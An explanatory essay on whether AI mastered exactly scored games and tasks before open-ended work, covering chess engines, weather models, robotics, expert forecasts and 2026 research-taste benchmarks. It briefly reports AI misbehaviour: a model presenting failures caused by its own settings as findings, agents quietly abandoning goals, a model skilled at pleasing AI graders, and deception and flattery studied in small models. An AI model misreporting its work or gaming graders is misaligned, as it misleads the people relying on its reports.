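Know-how is the hardest of the three to trace, because nobody can check how the decade would have gone without games. Some of it is visible in software, though. OpenAI trained the robot hand with the same system it had built to spread Dota 2 training over thousands of machines, and Akkaya and colleagues describe using it for both the block and the cube.

Some of the people who worked on games and simulators later moved to other areas of AI. Alec Radford, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei are all credited on Universe. Radford went on to lead the work on the first GPT models, Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei now heads Anthropic. Jerry Tworek, who worked on the robot hand, later led work on OpenAI's reasoning models. Silver and several other veterans of AlphaGo worked on AlphaProof.

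That evidence is suggestive but weak, because these laboratories hired strong researchers who might have done as well after a few years on something else. The *transformer*, the network design that made large language models practical, came from work on translation at Google. OpenAI may have learned from games that scaling up a simple method works, but it also learned this from language. In 2021 the company closed its robotics group, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained that progress was much faster in fields with plenty of data.

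### Why everyday tasks came through text

Two OpenAI projects show the contrast. In 2019, after months of training, the company's robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube some of the time. In 2020, GPT-3, a single network, could translate, summarise, answer questions and draft letters without separate training for any of these tasks. OpenAI trained it without a scoring rule for good letters or a simulator of their readers.

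Pre-training avoided both requirements because people had already done the tasks in writing. The internet holds millions of letters, recipes, complaints and apologies, and a network that learns to continue them learns to write passable ones. Learning by copying also avoids the long search for a first success that defeated Universe's agents. On this account, how early AI reaches a task depends on how much of the work people have recorded, and easy checking mainly affects how far AI improves afterwards.

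Someone who thinks verification drives progress can reasonably reply that predicting the next word is itself an exactly scored task. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. After "The capital of France is", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 is penalised 0.11, and one that gave it 0.1 is penalised 2.30. The check is instant, leaves no room for dispute and gives a graded score for every token. Next-word prediction meets Wei's five conditions about as well as chess does, and meets the last one better.

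The reply is correct about how the training works, but it changes the claim. Wei's law, as most people use it, ranks tasks by how easily someone can check the result, and a consoling letter ranks low. The exact score in pre-training measures how closely the model matches what a person wrote, not whether the letter consoled anyone. If an exact score for imitation counts, then every activity that people have recorded is exactly scored, and the law no longer predicts which ones AI will master first. The law could still make predictions if it added that imitation levels off near the standard of the people imitated, while training on a score for the result does not. That is close to what Silver and Sutton believe, and it means the exact score explains superhuman skill rather than early competence.

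### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has an exact score but no replay. If cheap replay were essential, AI should have made slow progress here.

DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather. The network took in the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, predicted the next six hours, and adjusted its weights by comparing its prediction with what had happened. To forecast ten days ahead, it used its own predictions as input for the next ones. It beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures that DeepMind tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

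Hurricanes are a harder test because there are few past storms to learn from. DeepMind opened its cyclone model to forecasters in June 2025 and said it had learned from nearly 5,000 past storms as well as the general weather record, whereas AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as older models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared its forecasts for the 2026 storms up to 6 September with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. The model predicted the storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well.

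An archive can stand in for a simulator in weather forecasting because a forecast does not change the weather. Researchers can test any number of forecasting methods on one recorded storm, including methods invented later. The same is true of text, since the next word in a book stays the same whatever the model guesses. But a greenhouse log only records how the tomatoes did with the watering that the grower chose, which is little evidence of how they would have done with half as much. A manager's records are limited in the same way. So an exact score and a long archive are enough for prediction tasks, but tasks that involve taking actions still need a simulator or real attempts.

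The archive is also finite. AlphaZero could always play another million games, but the Atlantic produces about 14 named storms a year, and researchers cannot collect extra examples of the kinds a model predicts badly. Meteorologists use a physics-based model to fill the gaps between past measurements in the archive, so GraphCast learned partly from the kind of program it later outperformed.

### Robots with general models

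Robot makers are now trying the method used to train language models. They train a single large network on recordings of many robots doing many jobs, then improve it through practice. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of the start-up Physical Intelligence say they expect scale and varied data to do for robots what they did for language. They think imitation alone will not be enough, so robots must also learn from their own attempts in the real world. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine.

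That is a much wider range than one hand and one cube. However, the company had collected demonstrations of those jobs, often by having people steer the robots, and the method's weakness is that it needs them. People had already written the internet's text for their own reasons, whereas somebody has to make nearly every robot recording on purpose. In 2025, Carmack suggested the harder test of asking a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

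Simulators remain the main alternative to recordings. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists several ways to narrow the gap besides randomisation, including training against simulated disturbances that an opponent chooses and using real measurements to correct the simulator, as the Zurich team did. Practice on real machines is still unusual. *The Open Ant* (July 2026), which offers researchers a cheap four-legged robot, remarks that reinforcement learning may be a victim of its success in simulation, since relatively few studies involve learning directly in the physical world. The robot's designers chose experiments that give a positive result within an hour, which is very little practice compared with the 13,000 simulated years used for the cube.

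## Whether the leads lasted

Programs have been ahead of the best chess players for almost thirty years, long enough to see whether the lead lasted. The answer depends on whether the lead is measured against people, the share of other work that people hand over to AI, or AI's progress on other tasks.

### Chess and checkers since 1997

Kasparov lost to Deep Blue by a single point, and matches between top players and programs stayed close for some years. Vladimir Kramnik drew with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs in 2003. Chess writers usually count Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in November 2005 as the last by a person against a leading program in a normal tournament game. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 the following year. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer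 than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 126 million.

Ratings give a rough idea of how much the gap has grown. A player rated D points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game. Deep Blue's 3.5 points out of 6 against Kasparov correspond to a lead of about 60 rating points, though six games are too few for a precise estimate. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851 in 1999. Magnus Carlsen's peaked at 2882 in 2014, the highest any person has reached. The 2020 version of Stockfish was rated about 3,400, some 520 points higher, so Carlsen at his peak could have expected about 5 points from 100 games against it. Engine ranking lists now put Stockfish above 3,600, which would reduce his expected score to fewer than 2 points.

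Engines earn these ratings by playing one another, so the figures are only loosely comparable with human ones. Handicap games are a more direct check. In January 2016 the program Komodo won a four-game match 2.5–1.5 against Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's top players, giving him a different advantage in each game, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. By 2025 a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, was beating grandmasters in fast games that it started without one of its knights.

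People have also improved, partly by studying with engines, but a person can play only so many games in a lifetime, while Stockfish's developers can run tens of thousands to confirm a gain of one or two rating points. Exact scoring helped programs overtake people, and it is still widening the gap.

The lead in checkers can grow no further, because the 2007 proof showed that even a perfect program can only draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. The lead in Go is the least secure of the three, because KataGo beats people who play normally but has lost to people who knew the ring trick. Nobody has published a comparable way of beating Stockfish at chess, perhaps because its search does not depend on a network to choose which replies to examine.

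### Teams of people and programs

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried a form of chess in which both players could consult a program during the game. He played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with both players using computers the match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

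In 2005 an online chess tournament let entrants use any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which program to trust in a given position and what to have it examine further. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a poor method. Writers on work and automation have since cited the result as a model of how people might cooperate with AI.

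It is less clear how long teams of people and programs kept their lead. At a similar event in 2014, such teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, according to a count that the technology writer Kevin Kelly popularised. The count does not show how many entrants there were of each kind or how fast their computers were. In a 2023 paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch compared players' results in ordinary, mixed and engine-only tournaments. Skill at ordinary chess did not help players in the mixed events and sometimes went with worse results. By then people seem to have contributed skill with the software rather than skill at chess.

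Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move and may use engines. In recent world championship finals, they have drawn almost every game. We can't tell from the results alone whether players no longer add anything to the engine or add too little to beat someone else using the same one. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player who improves slightly on a nearly perfect engine has no way to show it.

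On this evidence, a person working with a machine could still beat the machine alone for at least eight years after Deep Blue's win, and perhaps for close to twenty. That advantage later disappeared, though no one could say exactly when.

### Advice that players cannot check

Grandmasters now prepare for opponents by having engines analyse openings, often overnight, and then memorising the moves. Commentators rely on an engine's running estimate of who is ahead, and tournament officials compare a suspected cheat's moves with an engine's.

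Players cannot check much of this advice themselves. If Stockfish rates a quiet pawn move a quarter of a pawn better than the alternatives, a grandmaster can look at the main line, but the reason for the rating may be spread over thousands of variations. In practice, players usually check the advice by running a different engine, or the same one for longer. Even exact answers may be impossible to follow. Programmers have built complete tables for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, and in one of these endings the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. The tables guarantee that every move is correct, but nobody can explain what most of the moves are for.

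Catalini, Hui and Wu argued that people delegate work when they have the means to verify it. Chess fits that argument only indirectly, because players trust an engine for its record in thousands of exactly scored games rather than checking each move. A hospital could come to trust a diagnostic program in the same way if somebody followed up enough of its diagnoses. A company would struggle to build such a record for a program that handled its legal strategy, because each dispute happens once and lawyers disagree about why it turned out as it did.

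Chess players still play their own games, but they have probably delegated more of their analysis than people in most office jobs have. Nobody seems to have measured this on a common scale.

### The 2016 forecasts

Comparing games with other tasks requires dates for many tasks, preferably with forecasts made in advance. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) collected such forecasts for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in May and June 2016 from 352 machine-learning researchers, 21% of those they contacted. For each of 32 milestones, they asked a random group of at least 24 respondents when AI would be able to reach it. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of success, next to what happened.

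| Milestone | Can someone score it exactly? | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best people | Yes | 2019 | Missed |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Yes | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Yes | 2022 | Program above 99.8% of players in 2019, but not above the best |
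| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Mostly | 2022 | Robots folding laundry in homes in 2025, not shown to match shop speed |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | Yes | 2025 | 2020 |
| Write a school history essay that gets a high grade | No | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Sales only, and slowly | 2049 | No clear case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Yes | 2050 | 2025 |
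| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | The proofs, yes | 2059 | Proofs in 2026, choice of theorems less clear |

Some of these outcomes involve judgement. The essay date is based on the general quality of chatbots after GPT-4, and the Putnam date on a DeepSeek model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. Grace thought in 2020 that StarCraft was close but not settled as worded. Grace also noted that year that the organisers of the Angry Birds contest were citing the missed forecast as pressure to do better.

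Two months after AlphaGo's victory, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after no more practice games than a person gets, which they put at perhaps 50,000 for Lee Sedol. The combined forecast was 17.6 years, or around the end of 2033. AlphaGo Zero still played 4.9 million practice games, about a hundred times that number. Researchers evidently thought that most of AlphaGo's achievement depended on unlimited practice.

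Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones, against the 9 or so that the researchers had expected. Levermore graded the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the milestone was met, 0 if not). The researchers scored 0.19, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers did know something about which tasks would come first.

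Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers already expected AI to succeed at games early, so this result mainly corrects their timing and is not strong evidence against Wei's law. The order in which AI succeeded at different tasks is better evidence. It succeeded at poker and Atari three or four years before it could write a school essay, which supports the weak claim that AI masters checkable tasks sooner. But it succeeded at the Putnam contest, which is much easier to mark than an essay, about two years after the essay. Pre-training explains this well, because a model can write a passable essay by imitation, while contest problems required a skill that models acquired later through scored practice.

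The bestseller and the Putnam contest make an unusually good comparison because in 2016 researchers expected AI to manage them at about the same time, in 2049 and 2050 respectively. AI succeeded at the contest 25 years early but has had no clear success with the bestseller. A mathematics program can practise on old problems with known answers, while a novelist gets one sales figure per book, months after finishing it. This supports Wei's view, though it is only one comparison, and readers' reluctance to buy a machine's novel could also explain part of the gap.

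After chatbots arrived, researchers moved most of their forecasts earlier but some later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a 2023 survey that repeated the 32 questions. Compared with the 2022 survey, 21 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier.

### Mathematics and physics in 2026

The fastest recent gains have come in subjects with checkable answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so the test has almost no room to measure further progress. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a similar result in theoretical physics. Physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems that would each take a world expert in the right speciality about a day. The same model, allowed to search the literature and write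 programs, got 98% of the final answers right for an average of less than $3 a problem.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes such proofs. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

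The gap between AI's ability in mathematics and its ability in other fields has therefore widened since AlphaProof fell one point short of a gold medal in 2024. But a checker only confirms that a proof is valid. The 2016 milestone for mathematical research also required the program to come up with theorems worth proving, whereas OpenAI's model had worked from a list.

### Judging what is worth doing

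In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They were concerned that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research cover only work that is easy to score.

Their main evidence is an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The team asked researchers with two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions, then gave each question to an AI agent with thousands of dollars of computing and six days to work. These researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of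 their budget for model use unspent. When their own automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges these limits and the team's reputation for scepticism about runaway AI progress. The experiment is evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it cannot show that the gap is growing, which would take at least two rounds of the same test.

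*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark that isolates one part of research, choosing between proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Keeping only confident opinions from after the discussions raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77%. That left 92 pairs of proposals.

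The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs, less than two standard errors (about 5 points each) above the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50% despite leading on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but the early results are not encouraging. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other newer models scored near it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

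*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in four areas of computing. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of human communities. They were better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning those directions into concrete approaches.

Another benchmark, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026), seems at first to contradict this. It tested whether models can design experiments, using eight AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem and a numerical score. The model planned each experiment, a separate program did the coding, and the model then decided what to try next. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5 showed 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about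 a thirtieth of the cost.

A difference in scoring explains most of the disagreement. Each experiment in TasteVal produces a score that shows whether the model is getting closer. The proposals in TASTE have no such score, and somebody has to judge them before anyone carries them out. In an Anthropic study from the same month as TASTE, agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deceiving or flattering the user, and a benchmark measured whether each fix worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. So within a single occupation, AI did better than people at work that returns a score but worse at choosing what to work on.

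| Work | Who or what judges it | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level physics problems | Known answers | 98% correct | About a day each for the right expert |
| Designing experiments on a fixed problem | Numerical score | 2.3 times the expert's efficiency | 1, by definition |
| Choosing between safety proposals | Experienced researchers | 60% agreement | 77% agreement |
| Writing a paper on an open-ended question | Authors of the original study | Both papers rejected | Original studies, not yet published |

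Uneven progress of this kind would limit how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If AI did half of a project a hundred times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would still take just over half as long as before. AI as Normal Technology uses this reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to argue against expecting explosive progress.

### Open-ended work that models now do

Other results from 2026 suggest the gap is closing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics, planning projects and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the output as they would an employee's. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

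A score of 65% still meant that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with a limit so tight that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Newer models still fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the staff standard.

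But the researchers had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. The strong claim rules out this kind of erosion, since charts have no agreed score. The erosion also fits Catalini, Hui and Wu's account, because a colleague can see at a glance whether a basic chart is good enough.

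Users describe a similar change. In November, Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, asked Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could show his readers. In one attempt it produced a video with a twist ending, which he rated at about the level of a human expert in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). Mollick thinks the remaining gaps no longer consist of simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is less favourable about a rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader would mark highly. A model trained largely on scored tasks could well turn out like that. Each account is one person's impression, and the models come from different companies, so the difference may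 reflect how each company trains its models as much as the limits of AI.

General models have also caught up in games that nobody built a special program for. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 expecting that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even in games that AI could solve. That prediction failed about six months after the launch. Both tests have clear goals and run in software, so they show general models gaining on specialised game programs, but not that AI's progress in open-ended work is catching up with its progress in games.

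### How much a few games can prove

The list of games is short, and DeepMind built the programs for Go, Atari and StarCraft II with overlapping staff and methods, so their successes are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. The size of games' lead over the school essay also depends on the starting point. It was about 26 years counted from chess in 1997 and about three years counted from Atari in 2020.

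Researchers also chose games partly because they seemed manageable, as Samuel and Shannon did. A history of such choices will contain more successes than a random sample of exactly scored tasks would, and Angry Birds shows that an exact score does not guarantee success on schedule. Arimaa provides a check, because Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed it in 2002 to be easy for people and hard for computers. It uses a chess set, but a player has about 17,000 possible turns on average, against 35 in chess. Syed offered a prize for the first program that could beat top players, and David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, won it in 2015. So programs also succeeded at a game designed to be hard for them, though this took over a decade and Arimaa had far fewer players than Go.

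Companies also spend much more on training models to program than on training them to run greenhouses, which could be why programming has progressed faster. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics tests but reached only 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Work in both fields is easy to check automatically, so something else must explain why a model is better at one than the other, and the companies' priorities are an obvious candidate.

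However, easy checking may itself attract the money that produces a lead. OpenAI closed its robotics group because other fields had more data, and companies like to invest where they can see progress. If money does produce the lead, a government or company that paid for years of slow, expensive testing in a neglected field could shrink the gap without making the work any easier to check.

Progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to see. Wei himself expected hard-to-verify benchmarks to stay unpopular, so AI could get better at running meetings for years without the improvement appearing on any chart. The tests that do exist are often too small. With 92 pairs, TASTE could not reliably distinguish a model that would agree with researchers on 60% of pairs in the long run from one that would agree on 65%. If the two models judged separate sets of pairs, each would need nearly 1,500 by the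 usual statistical standards. A year's steady improvement in judgement could therefore go unnoticed on TASTE.

The scoring also limits how much ability these tests can measure. TASTE rewards agreement with a particular group of researchers, so a model with better judgement would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. *IdeaTaste* has a related problem, because a good idea that no human community takes up will not match any published paper. Both tests can show a model approaching human judgement, but neither could easily show a model surpassing it. Exactly scored games don't have this limit, which is how AlphaGo's 37th move could look like a mistake at first and later be studied by professionals.

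The errors do not all favour open-ended work. Judges can overrate fluent writing, and a panel of language models can share the faults of the model it is marking. Tests of checkable work have a ceiling, since a model that scores 98% on FrontierMath this year can hardly improve on it next year, however much better it becomes. Plotting both kinds of score over time would then make the gap seem to close only because scores on the easier test were already near the maximum. The two open-ended research questions on which agents failed in 2026 leave plenty of room for improvement, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat that kind of test with newer models.
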